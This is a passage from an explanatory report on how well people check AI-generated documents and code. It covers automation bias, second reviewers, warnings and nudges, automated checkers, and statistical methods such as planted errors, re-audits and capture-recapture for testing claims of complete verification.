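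Another of He and colleagues' findings also counts against the idea that more AI output overwhelms reviewers and quality collapses. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, AI-written ones were just as likely as others to get a human review, drew about 9 percent more comments, and took about 20 percent longer to get from first review to completion. Reviewers at this company do not seem to have approved AI code without checking it properly.

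The evidence on quality is thin, though. He and colleagues warn that reversals and quick fixes miss many defects, service failures and maintenance problems. A company can reverse a bad change only after somebody notices it. The AI reviewers may also have caught some of what people no longer looked for. The reassuring result may not carry over to documents, because running software usually reveals some of its faults, whereas a wrong growth rate in a market report doesn't make anything crash.

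Reviewers at other organisations are also writing fewer comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36 percent as many comments per 1,000 lines on AI-assisted changes as they had written on code in early 2024, and 46 percent as many on other changes. The similar fall in both groups suggests that reviewers were short of time in general, but some of the other changes probably involved AI too, because the study could identify AI use only where it left traces. AI-assisted changes were also less likely to get a human review, typically by about 8 percentage points.

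When people do review AI output, they may put more effort into each item. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. It also cites work showing that many AI-generated pull requests get no review.

### How a review turns into a signature

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 percent of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. Over half reported making mistakes at work because they had relied on it too much. In a 2025 EY survey, fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI content, and in Germany 27 percent did.

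These surveys cover AI users in general, and someone with a formal duty to review should check more often. The answers also don't show how often a person skipped the check, or whether the output mattered. In Ryser and colleagues' own survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, one participant reported trusting ChatGPT completely "if it's ok to be wrong" but only 70 to 80 percent when the answer had to be correct. Among participants who had encountered hallucinations, 58 percent said they recognized them by their poor content, so they were in effect checking whether the output seemed plausible.

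Requiring people to review everything can make the checks shallower. If output triples, total review hours stay the same and every document must still be reviewed, the average time per document has to fall by two thirds. The company in He and colleagues' study relieved some of this pressure by letting 32 percent of pull requests go without human review. If it had required human review for all of them, it would have needed about 310 reviews for every 89 it used to do. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each would have had 2.3 times as many reviews to complete.

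The easiest way to meet such a quota is to approve documents without reading them, and approval takes one click whether or not the reviewer opened the document. In the commentary *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, medical billing analyst Bala (2026) warns clinics against filling the time that AI saves with more appointments, because physicians need some of it to check the notes. Bala also advises clinics to track how many notes go out unedited (nearly 15 percent at UC Davis), although a physician can edit a note without reading all of it.

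## Do second reviewers, warnings or better tools close the gap?

The obvious remedy for a reviewer who approves work without reading it is to add a second reviewer. If two reviewers each miss a share *m* of the errors, and their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given error is *m*². When *m* is 20 percent, only 4 percent of errors remain. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives a similar example, in which two inspectors who each find 70 percent of defects together find 91 percent, and three find 97.3 percent.

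Real reviewers tend to miss the same errors. To allow for that, score a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. Each reviewer's score has a variance of *m*(1 − *m*), and the covariance of the two scores is that variance times their correlation, ρ. The chance that both miss an error is the independent value plus the covariance:

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

If *m* is 0.2 and ρ is 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, so 12% of errors survive, three times as many as if the reviewers' misses were independent. If ρ is 1, the second reviewer catches no errors that the first missed.

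Two reviewers who never speak to each other can still have correlated misses, because some errors are harder to find than others. In the invented firm described earlier, reviewers catch 95 percent of 400 easy errors and 30 percent of 100 hard ones. One reviewer leaves 90 errors. A second with the same skills, working separately, reduces that to 50, of which 49 are hard. Squaring the average miss rate of 18 percent would have predicted about 16 remaining errors. For these figures, the formula gives a ρ of 0.46.

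The draft probably raises the correlation further, because both reviewers start from the same wrong answers and the same gaps.

Reviewers may also rely on each other, which can raise *m*. If ρ is 0.5 and each reviewer's miss rate rises from 20 to 31 percent because a colleague is also checking, the pair misses about as many errors as one reviewer working alone with a 20 percent miss rate.

### When two people share the checking

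Social loafing is putting less effort into a task because others share it. Domeinski and colleagues (2007) and Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, studied it in people monitoring an automated system. Those who believed a crewmate was also monitoring the system checked it less often and ran a higher risk of missing failures. But people working alone checked so thoroughly that the researchers couldn't tell whether a pair would do better.

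In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 participants run a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. An automated system diagnosed the state of a reaction chamber 144 times, and participants could verify each diagnosis by opening two readings. Some participants worked alone, while others were told that a partner at the next workstation shared this task and that only the team's performance would count.

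| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| Person working alone | 112.3 |
| Person working with a partner | 84.6 |
| Checked by at least one partner | 125.0 |

The difference between 125.0 and 112.3 was not statistically significant, so Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing could cancel the benefit of a second person. With so few pairs, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also measured checking rather than error detection, because the automation never made a mistake.

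The pairs seem to have lost coverage because each partner checked fewer diagnoses than people working alone did. Two people who each check 84.6 diagnoses at random would cover about 119 between them, so the partners did not duplicate each other's work more than chance would predict. If each partner had kept up the solo rate, the pair would have covered about 137.

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared a monitoring task and expected only a team evaluation each found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and as pairs they did no better than one person. When people sharing the task expected feedback on their own performance, they each monitored about as well as people working alone, and their pairs did better than individuals. A firm that requires two signatures on each document could therefore record which reviewer found each error.

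A second reviewer who can see the first one's findings may loaf a little but can still be useful. Cymek had people search simulated mammograms for rare targets in two experiments, each with about 20 people working alone and 40 in pairs. When second inspectors could not see the first inspectors' marks, she found no loafing, and the pairs found more targets than individuals but raised more false alarms. When second inspectors could see the marks, they spent significantly less time searching than the first inspectors, but they found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. These pairs also found more targets than people working alone.

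In an earlier laboratory experiment that Cymek describes, participants checked a document for errors, a task closer to office work. They spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable colleague had already reviewed it, but did not reduce their effort when the first reviewer was less reliable. A junior employee who checks a document after a respected partner may therefore add little.

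Hospitals often have a second nurse recalculate a drug dose. The evidence Cymek cites on these double checks comes from interviews. The risks identified were that staff feel less responsible, skip checks under time pressure and defer to senior colleagues. Interviews can't establish how many wrong doses the checks stop. Studies of cancer detection when two radiologists read each mammogram have had mixed results. Some found slightly more cancers than with one reader, one found no difference, and another found that false alarms outweighed the gain.

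A person who checks AI output may in effect already be the second reviewer. In an experiment reported in *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), some participants looked for defects on circuit boards that a robot had already inspected. Thubron's summary of the finding, in *Working with robots and AI could lead to human complacency*, is that people put in less effort when they believe a teammate, including a robot, has done the hard part.

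### What warnings change

Warnings are easy to give, but they may change people's beliefs about a tool without making them check its output more. Researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for both kinds of task. According to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, students warned about summaries were significantly more likely to verify them. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked the answers.

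Some students said they already trusted AI with mathematics. Others blamed the time limit, which the researchers had set to imitate real deadlines. Co-author Chi B. Vu concluded that "awareness alone isn't enough". The result for summaries is encouraging, but a student can check a summary and still miss the error in it.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap between attitudes and reasoning among 1,223 people. A warning designed to lower trust in AI-generated information did so, but a misleading article still influenced participants' reasoning about as much. A standard disclaimer that AI information may mislead had no effect.

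Training hasn't solved the problem either. The AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial and the forewarned students in Skitka's flight task still made many errors.

Feedback and money have worked somewhat better. Scientific American describes an experiment at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School that paid participants for correct answers and told them after each item whether they had been right. Both measures reduced deference to faulty AI, but neither eliminated it. In an office, someone would have to know the right answer to give such feedback.

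The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. Many office systems add this extra work by requiring a comment, a new draft and another round of review for a correction.

### A traffic light beside the AI's advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific kind of warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June. They randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to two groups. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

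One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw two "nudges". The first nudge gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set expectations. The second rated the recommendation for each case with a number and a coloured traffic light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families.

Physicians given the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The reviewers who scored them did not know which group each physician was in. In the team's earlier trial, deliberate errors in three of six cases had lowered scores by 14 points. If the harm was similar here, the cues recovered about half of it, though the interval ranges from a tenth to nearly all.

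The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases. A cue that makes physicians doubt wrong advice may also make them doubt correct advice, so the cues could have lowered scores on the three cases with correct advice. The average would be the same whether the cues raised scores on the three cases with flawed advice by 15.2 points and had no effect on the others, or raised them by 20.2 points and lowered scores on the others by 5.

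In a clinic, where far less than half of the advice may be wrong, the difference matters. If a share *w* of the advice is wrong, the net effect in that second scenario is

20.2*w* − 5(1 − *w*),

which is negative when *w* is below about 20 percent. The 5-point loss is invented, but any loss on correct advice would weigh more heavily as the AI improves. A hospital therefore needs separate results for right and wrong advice before it adopts such cues.

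The trial also can't show which cue worked. Reminding physicians of ChatGPT's general accuracy resembles an ordinary warning, whereas the traffic light points to particular cases and depends on three other models detecting the errors. If the traffic light accounted for most of the effect, the trial is mainly evidence for automated checking. Those models may also detect planted errors more easily than errors ChatGPT makes itself.

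### A citation check that nobody ran

In August 2026, lawyers defending the insurer State Farm in Los Angeles learned that their opponents could not find several cases the defence had cited. One of the defence lawyers, Jacquelene Robinson, reviewed the filings and reported that seven citations, across eight documents, were to cases that did not exist. She also found wrong case names and quotations that did not appear in the decisions, according to Brinsa in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*.

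Robinson had used Irys, an AI platform for legal work. She said she had mistakenly believed that it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations internally. Irys's current documentation describes a separate Cite Check function, which confirms that a citation exists, its details are accurate and the decision is still good law. Brinsa, who writes a commentary site about AI failures, cautions that the documentation doesn't establish which version or features Robinson had.

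The case shows that people may skip a check because of what they believe about their software. It isn't evidence that automated citation checkers miss fake cases, because it is unclear whether any checker ran. A firm could avoid skipped checks by requiring the checker's report for each filing, with the date and the list of citations it examined. Someone would still have to check whether the cited cases support the filing's claims, because none of Irys's three tests replaces that check.

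### What automated checkers catch and flag

Checking software works best where it can make exact comparisons. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a checker for reports on damaged medical devices. Ordinary code compares dates, numbers and serial numbers with the input, and treats 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 as the same date. For free text, the system measures how close each statement is in meaning to the source material. It detected over 83 percent of fabrications in structured items and 72 percent in free text, and reports took 30 percent less time to create.

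The lower rate for free text makes sense, since most measures would rate "the pump failed after the fall" and "the pump failed before the fall" as close in meaning. Both figures are detection rates, so they don't measure how many correct statements the checker would flag.

False alarms can use up the time that a checker saves. A lawyer who spends ten minutes on each of 100 alarms will lose about ten hours to passages with nothing wrong if six in ten alarms are false, which is roughly GPT-5's rate on the legal briefs.

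General-purpose models can perform very poorly as second reviewers when given no special instructions. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) inserted 145 errors into 55 computer science manuscripts and had two models review them. The models found 12.1 percent of the errors. Adding a sentence that told them to verify numbers and figures raised this to 22.2 percent.

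The two models also missed different kinds of error. Given only the text of the papers and the ordinary instructions, Pixtral-Large found 36 percent of the numbers that contradicted others in the paper, while Qwen2.5-VL found 1 percent. Neither found any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. Half of the reviews written from text alone described figures that the models had not received. Both models are well behind those of late 2026, so a current system would probably find more of these errors. Alharbi still shows that a firm should test its AI reader on the errors that matter to the firm, instead of assuming that a second model will find what the first got wrong.

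A checker is also less useful if people read an item less carefully after it has passed. The table below combines the 72 percent detection rate for free text with the roughly 74 percent of wrong answers that lay readers caught when they had the full article. The calculation is only an illustration, because the figures come from different tasks and it assumes that the person and the software miss errors independently.

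| Process | Errors left |
|---|---|
| Person alone, catching 74% | 26% |
| Checker, then a person who still catches 74% of the rest | 7% |
| Checker, then a person who catches 40% of the rest | 17% |
| Checker, then a person who approves whatever it passed | 28% |

In the last row, the firm has bought a checker and ended up slightly worse off than with a careful person alone.

Radiology offers some evidence of this kind of reassurance. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents read mammograms and then reassessed their readings with AI. When they changed their confidence but not their classification, their main stated reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, which is about collapsed lungs, warns that junior doctors benefit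 most from a correct AI alert but may suffer most from a wrong one.

Checking tools that show the evidence may encourage less reliance than those that give a verdict, so a tool that opens the cited page at the right paragraph may be safer than one that puts a green tick beside the citation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations increased over-reliance, except where checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the task alone. This fits the CSIRO experiment, where readers given retrieved passages caught about twice as many wrong answers as those given an AI explanation.

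### Answering before looking

Another way to reduce a draft's influence is to have reviewers form their own answer before they see the draft. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance on AI. Microsoft's (2024) review of about 50 papers also lists cognitive forcing among the emerging remedies.

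People who answer before seeing the machine's answer may still change their minds afterwards. In experiments modelled on drone warfare, which Scientific American also describes, participants classified images as civilians or enemy combatants before a robot commented on their choice. Their first judgements were mostly accurate and the robot's feedback was random, yet they changed their minds in most cases where it disagreed.

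A document reviewer should reopen the source when there is a disagreement, instead of deciding whom to trust. To check a growth rate, the reviewer could hide the number in the draft, find the rate in the source and write it down before comparing the two. If the reviewer wrote 11 percent and the draft has 14, one of the figures probably comes from the wrong row or year, and rechecking the table will usually show which. Double data entry works on the same principle, since the second person never sees the first entry.

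The method should also help with omissions, although none of these experiments tested that. A clinician who lists the diagnosis, drugs and allergies from memory before opening the AI's note can compare the note with the list. Writing down five items takes perhaps half a minute and might expose a missing allergy that another careful reading would not.

The main objection to showing AI advice after a person's own answer is time. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) acknowledges that this order slows people down. The delay is much longer for long documents, because forming an answer first means doing most of the work the AI was supposed to save. In Gartlehner's study, checking Claude's tables saved a median of 41 minutes per study compared with human-only work. A reviewer who had to extract every element before looking at Claude's tables would probably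 lose most of that saving.

### Checking the riskiest claims first

A firm could reserve the slow method for the claims most likely to be wrong or to do harm. At 45.8 seconds per fact, the reviewer with two hours to check 1,000 facts can properly check 157. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 facts are wrong and that the reviewer catches 74 percent of the errors among the facts they check. If they choose facts at random, they will check about eight wrong ones and catch six. If a risk ranking puts half of the errors among the 157 facts they check, they will catch 18 or 19 of those 25 errors.

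Selection would also raise the share of errors among the facts the reviewer checks from 5 to 16 percent, which should weaken the prevalence effect. But no one would properly check the other 843 facts, which would still contain 25 errors. The firm could no longer claim to have verified everything, although it would remove three times as many errors as it would by choosing facts at random.

All of this depends on how the items are ranked by risk. A reviewer's own sense of risk can be a poor guide, since the Boston students didn't check the mathematics even after a warning. Clinicians who concentrate on the assessment and plan may also overlook errors in the physical examination. It would be safer to base the ranking on errors found in past documents and the harm each kind could do, so that a drug dose ranks above the spelling of a street name.

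There is little direct evidence for risk-based review of AI text. The traffic light in the nudge trial drew physicians' attention to doubtful cases, but they had only six cases and no backlog, so the trial didn't test whether they could safely neglect the green ones.

### Ranking the measures

The list below ranks each measure by the strength of the evidence that it helps people catch more errors. A measure near the bottom may still be worth using if it takes little time or money.

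| Rank | Measure | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A second person who works without seeing the first one's findings, with feedback to each | Several controlled experiments measured detection, though not on AI-written documents |
| 2 | Answering before seeing the AI's answer | Experiments found less over-reliance, but mostly on short decisions, and people can still abandon a correct answer |
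| 3 | Case-by-case accuracy ratings beside the AI's advice | One randomised trial with physicians, still a preprint, with an uncertain effect on correct advice |
| 4 | Automated checkers | Tests show what the software catches, but seldom what a person using it catches |
| 5 | Concentrating on high-risk claims | The arithmetic is persuasive, but there is little direct testing |
| 6 | General warnings and training | Several experiments found small, patchy or no effects |

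Adding a second signature would rank near the bottom of these measures if the reviewers neither work separately nor get individual feedback. In the 2018 monitoring experiment, pairs working under those conditions found no more failures than one person.

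## How can a claim of complete verification be tested?

A firm that adopts some of these measures still has to find out whether they worked. It can't tell from its log of corrections alone, because reviewers who corrected 10 errors may have missed one more or 40 more.

Software engineers face this problem when they decide whether to inspect a document again. Briand, El Emam and colleagues describe two rules of thumb in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*. One compares the number of defects found with the historical average, treating an unusually high number as a sign of a bad document and an unusually low number as a sign of a bad inspection. But a very good document also yields few defects, and a bad document that inspectors only skim can yield an average number. The other rule sets a minimum and a maximum number of defects based on the document's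 length, which tempts inspectors to stop once they have reached the minimum.

A firm can get better evidence by planting errors, auditing approved work again, comparing two independent reviews, or examining records of how reviewers worked.

### Planting errors in live work

Airports test their baggage screeners this way during normal shifts. Real weapons rarely turn up, so software called threat image projection adds X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught an average of 88 percent of these projected threats. At many airports, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

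The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), which the UK has kept in amended form, sets out the detailed rules. The system must not warn screeners that a false image is coming. Afterwards it must notify them of the image, whether they caught or missed it, and of any alarm they raised when no false image had been shown. It stores each screener's results for at least 12 months, and the aviation authority regularly checks that the images are realistic.

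Realistic test items are hard to make. When 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 false-threat images, they judged about 34 percent to contain a visual flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 percent for images of loose items in a tray and 8 percent for images of bags. Screeners who learn to spot awkward images will score better on the test than they would on real weapons. An error planted in a document can be just as conspicuous if it clashes with the next sentence.

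Planting errors also changes the review by making errors more frequent and giving reviewers regular feedback. That is a benefit if the firm plants errors all year, but if it plants them for only one week, that week's detection rate may not apply to the rest of the year.

A planted error, unlike a false gun on a screen, sits in a text that somebody may send to a client, so the firm has to be certain of removing it. It should keep the clean draft and record the place and original wording of every planted error. Once the reviewer approves the document, the system should reveal the planted errors, restore the original wording and block release until it has confirmed every restoration. Searching for the planted words isn't enough, because the reviewer may have changed other passages to match them. If a planted error changes a growth rate from 11 to 14 percent, for example, the reviewer may rewrite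 the conclusion to match, and restoring the 11 won't repair the conclusion. It is safer never to release the planted copy and to have someone else review the clean draft, although the firm then pays for two reviews. For prescriptions and medical notes, planting the errors in copies of closed cases would be safer still.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. Briand and colleagues trace the idea to a 1972 report by Harlan Mills, who proposed seeding software with artificial defects before testing it. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, their detection rate is 70 percent. If they also find 35 real errors, there are probably about 50 in total (35/0.7), so about 15 remain undetected.

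With only 20 planted errors, the estimate is rough. The 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 46 to 88 percent, so from 5 to 42 real errors could remain. With 200 planted errors and a detection rate of 80 percent, the margin would shrink to about plus or minus six points. But if the firm divided those 200 equally among four kinds of error, the margin for each kind would be about 11 points.

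The estimate also assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find. Briand and colleagues cite an objection from software researchers that planted defects are much easier to find. If reviewers in the example catch 70 percent of planted errors but only half of the real ones, 35 real errors remain instead of 15.

Test results can also be incomplete or unreliable. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US government's audit office, found that airports' records of false-threat results were incomplete in every fiscal year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software. In a separate programme, role players tried to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. In 2015, the Transportation Security Administration decided that the programme's earlier results were unreliable and that screeners had probably performed worse than their pass rates suggested.

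### Auditing approved outputs again

A re-audit measures how many real errors remain after review, which planting errors can only estimate. The firm gives a random sample of approved outputs to an auditor who has not seen the reviewers' notes, and the auditor checks each output against its sources.

Suppose the auditor examines 300 outputs and finds no errors. If a share *p* of all approved outputs is faulty, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains no faulty ones is

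(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent, so 1 percent is the 95 percent upper bound. In a batch of 10,000 outputs, that allows up to about 100 faulty ones. The true number could be zero, but the sample is too small to show it. The bound is approximately 3/*n*, where *n* is the sample size.

Auditors miss errors too. If an auditor catches only a share *a* of faulty outputs, the bound rises to about 3/(*an*). For an auditor who catches 80 percent, a clean sample of 300 gives a bound of 3/(0.8 × 300), or 1.25 percent.

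| Outputs audited, with no errors found | Upper bound if the auditor misses nothing | Faulty outputs allowed in 10,000 | Upper bound if the auditor catches 80% | Faulty outputs allowed in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 300 | 3.7% | 370 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 | 1.25% | 125 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | 0.37% | 37 |

Even the 1.25 percent bound may be too low, because an auditor who catches 80 percent of errors in general will probably catch fewer of those that got past a reviewer. In the invented firm whose reviewers leave 20 easy errors and 70 hard ones, an auditor with the same skills would find 19 of the easy errors and 21 of the hard ones. That is 40 of 90, or 44 percent, compared with 82 percent of the errors in unreviewed work. With one error per faulty output, the bound for a clean sample of 300 would then be about 2.25 percent. The firm should therefore measure its auditor's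 detection rate with errors that reviewers have missed before. Mixing these into the sample also gives the auditor a reason not to assume approved work is clean.

The sample has to be random. If a manager picks the reports, or leaves out those sent in a hurry, the bound doesn't apply to the rest. A sample from March also doesn't cover a model the firm adopted in April.

If the auditor does find faulty outputs, the bound rises. Three faulty outputs in 300 give an estimate of 1 percent and an upper bound of about 2.6 percent, or 260 in 10,000. Correcting those three doesn't guarantee a fault-free batch, because nobody has rechecked the other 9,700 outputs.

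An audit of this size doesn't take very long. Lay readers in the CSIRO experiment took 45.8 seconds per judgement, and at that rate 300 outputs with five facts each would take about 19 hours. Specialist reports with dozens of claims each would take far longer.

### Estimating missed errors from two reviews

Biologists count animals with a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch carry marks. If most do, the first catch must have included most of the fish in the lake.

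The mathematician George Pólya applied the same reasoning to misprints. In his version, which appears under the name Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, two people read the same proofs independently. If there are *M* misprints, and the readers notice each one with probabilities *p* and *q*, they should find about *Mp* and *Mq* misprints, with about *Mpq* in common. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third leaves *M*, so

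total errors ≈ (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both.

Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors, the other finds 35, and 28 of the errors are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 35 / 28, or 50. Together they found 40 + 35 − 28, or 47, so about 3 remain. The overlap also gives each reviewer's detection rate. The first found 28 of the second's 35 errors, or 80 percent, and the second found 28 of the first's 40, or 70 percent.

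Three is only a rough estimate. In *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, Webster and Kemp (2012) derive a formula for the average number of missed items, assuming that all possible totals are equally likely beforehand. For these figures, the formula gives an average of 4 missed errors with a standard deviation of about 2.9, so any number from zero to about ten is plausible.

The method assumes that the two reviewers work separately. If the second can see the first's marks, the overlap grows and the estimate of total errors falls. The estimate rises if one reviewer concentrates on citations and the other on figures, because they will find few of the same errors even if together they find nearly all of them. The reviewers also have to agree on which findings are real errors before they count, since one reviewer's false alarms would inflate the total.

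Errors that are hard for everyone to find cause a more serious problem. *Analysis of a capture-recapture estimator for the size of populations* (2011) notes that the estimate is too low when the same individuals are hard to catch both times, even if the two samples are independent. At the invented firm with 400 easy errors and 100 hard ones, two reviewers working separately will each find 410 errors, with 370 in common (361 easy and 9 hard). The formula gives 410 × 410 / 370, or about 454 errors. The reviewers have already found 450, so the firm would conclude that about four remain when there are 50.

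The large overlap comes mostly from easy errors, and using the formula means wrongly taking it as evidence that the reviewers are just as good at finding hard ones. An omission that neither reviewer would notice doesn't change any of the three counts.

Software researchers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults inspections miss (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*). Briand and colleagues tested the method on inspections of requirements documents by professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. These documents describe in words what a system should do, so inspecting them is closer to checking a report than to checking code. The researchers could check the estimates against a list of the known defects in each document.

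The estimates were usually too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With three, even the best version had a median error of more than 27 percent. With four or five, the versions that allow some defects to be harder to find than others had median errors between 5 and 16 percent. Few firms will pay four people to read every report, but they could pay them to read a sample.

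Sorting errors by difficulty can also help. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam proposed correcting the estimate with a filter based on past experience. Briand and colleagues report that the filters separate defects that many inspectors found from those that few found. They also report that the test used a document with spelling and grammatical errors. A firm could similarly make separate estimates for citations, figures and omissions. If two reviewers find hardly any of the same errors of one kind, the estimate for that kind will be very uncertain, but the overlap on easy errors won't hide that uncertainty.

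### What process records can disprove

Review software can record how long a reviewer had each document open, which sources they opened and what they changed. These records are easy to collect and cover every output, but they are more useful for disproving a claim of complete verification than for confirming it.

| Record | What it can disprove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Forty seconds on a report with 50 citations | That the reviewer read the cited sources during that time | After an hour, that the reviewer spent it reading |
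| No cited source opened | That the reviewer did a support check in the system | After opening every source, that they compared it with the claim |
| Text changed after approval | That the reviewer approved the final version | If nothing changed, that the approved version was right |

A reviewer with no record of opening a source may have read it on paper or already know it well, so a firm should ask before it accuses anyone. Someone who knows that the firm tracks opened files can also click on every link without reading any of the sources. The presence or absence of edits proves little, as the portal study and the UC Davis notes showed.

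The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has suggested looking for reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), if these reviewers can't show that they genuinely assessed the outputs, their decisions may legally count as fully automated. Routine agreement doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless, because a careful reviewer would also agree with a system that is nearly always right. Planting errors in the outputs would help distinguish a careful reviewer from one who approves everything.

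### Who already asks for such tests

The airport rules show that a regulator can make planted tests compulsory. The closest match for AI is the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) published in May 2026 for institutions that use automated systems to make or recommend decisions about people. The EDPS oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.

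The checklist includes a review by managers of performance measures such as the error detection rate. It also includes regular "anomaly injections", with a record of how accurately and quickly staff respond, as long as the tests don't harm anyone or impair the staff's work. Other items are records of every override, independent outside audits and sampling of decision logs (for example, 10 percent of them).

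A fixed percentage is a poor guide to sample size. Ten percent of 10,000 outputs is 1,000, and finding no errors in them puts an upper bound of about 0.3 percent on the error rate. Ten percent of 300 outputs is 30, and if those contain no errors, up to roughly 9 percent of the batch could still be faulty.

The EDPS presents the checklist as a voluntary self-assessment, not a test of legal compliance. It doesn't ask institutions to report how many errors remain after review or how uncertain that number is.

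ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, says organisations should document their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. They should also log overrides with reasons and give reviewers a manageable caseload. The guidance suggests "mystery shopping" as an option, using deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. This comes close to a planted-error test, but the guidance concerns decisions that affect people's data rights, so a consultancy that drafts market reports with a chatbot would have to adopt it by choice.

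Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that a checklist can lead auditors to assume that oversight works without testing it. For example, an auditor can confirm that staff received training on automation bias without learning whether they catch a wrong output. Auditors can instead test whether overseers detect errors and override them correctly, but such studies need time and specialists, and the results may not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, using empirical tests where a checklist leaves doubt. At the time of the paper, European and international standards bodies were still drafting standards for human oversight.

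### What a credible statement would report

A client who reads "A person verifies every output" learns only the review rate. A firm that has run these tests could publish a statement like the following example, whose figures are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit checked | 10,000 market reports issued from January to June |
| Type of check | Reviewers opened the source for every citation and figure and recomputed every calculated figure, but did not look for omissions |
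| Measured detection rate | Reviewers caught 160 of 200 planted errors, or 80 percent (95 percent interval 74 to 85) |
| Sample audited | 300 approved reports, chosen at random; the auditor had not seen the reviewers' notes and caught 80 of 100 errors of a kind that reviewers had missed before |
| Residual rate | No faulty reports found; 95 percent upper bound of 1.25 percent, or 125 reports |

The unit of an error rate has to be clear because a rate per fact looks much better than a rate per report. If 1 percent of facts are wrong and each report contains 50 facts, about 39 percent of reports will contain at least one error, assuming errors occur at random.

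The other figures cover only the errors that this type of check looks for. Nobody in this example looked for omissions, so the 1.25 percent doesn't include them. The auditor's detection rate is also uncertain. Detecting 80 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate as low as 71 percent, which would raise the bound to about 1.4 percent, or 140 reports.

Publishing all five items also lets a reader compare them with the log of corrections. Suppose the log shows that reviewers corrected 1,000 reports, each with a single error. If they catch 80 percent of errors, there were originally 1,250 and 250 remain, which is twice the bound from the audit. The planted errors may have been harder to find than the real ones, in which case reviewers catch more than 80 percent of real errors. Or the auditor may be missing the same errors as the reviewers, so the firm should have someone with different expertise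 check the sample before it publishes the 1.25 percent figure.
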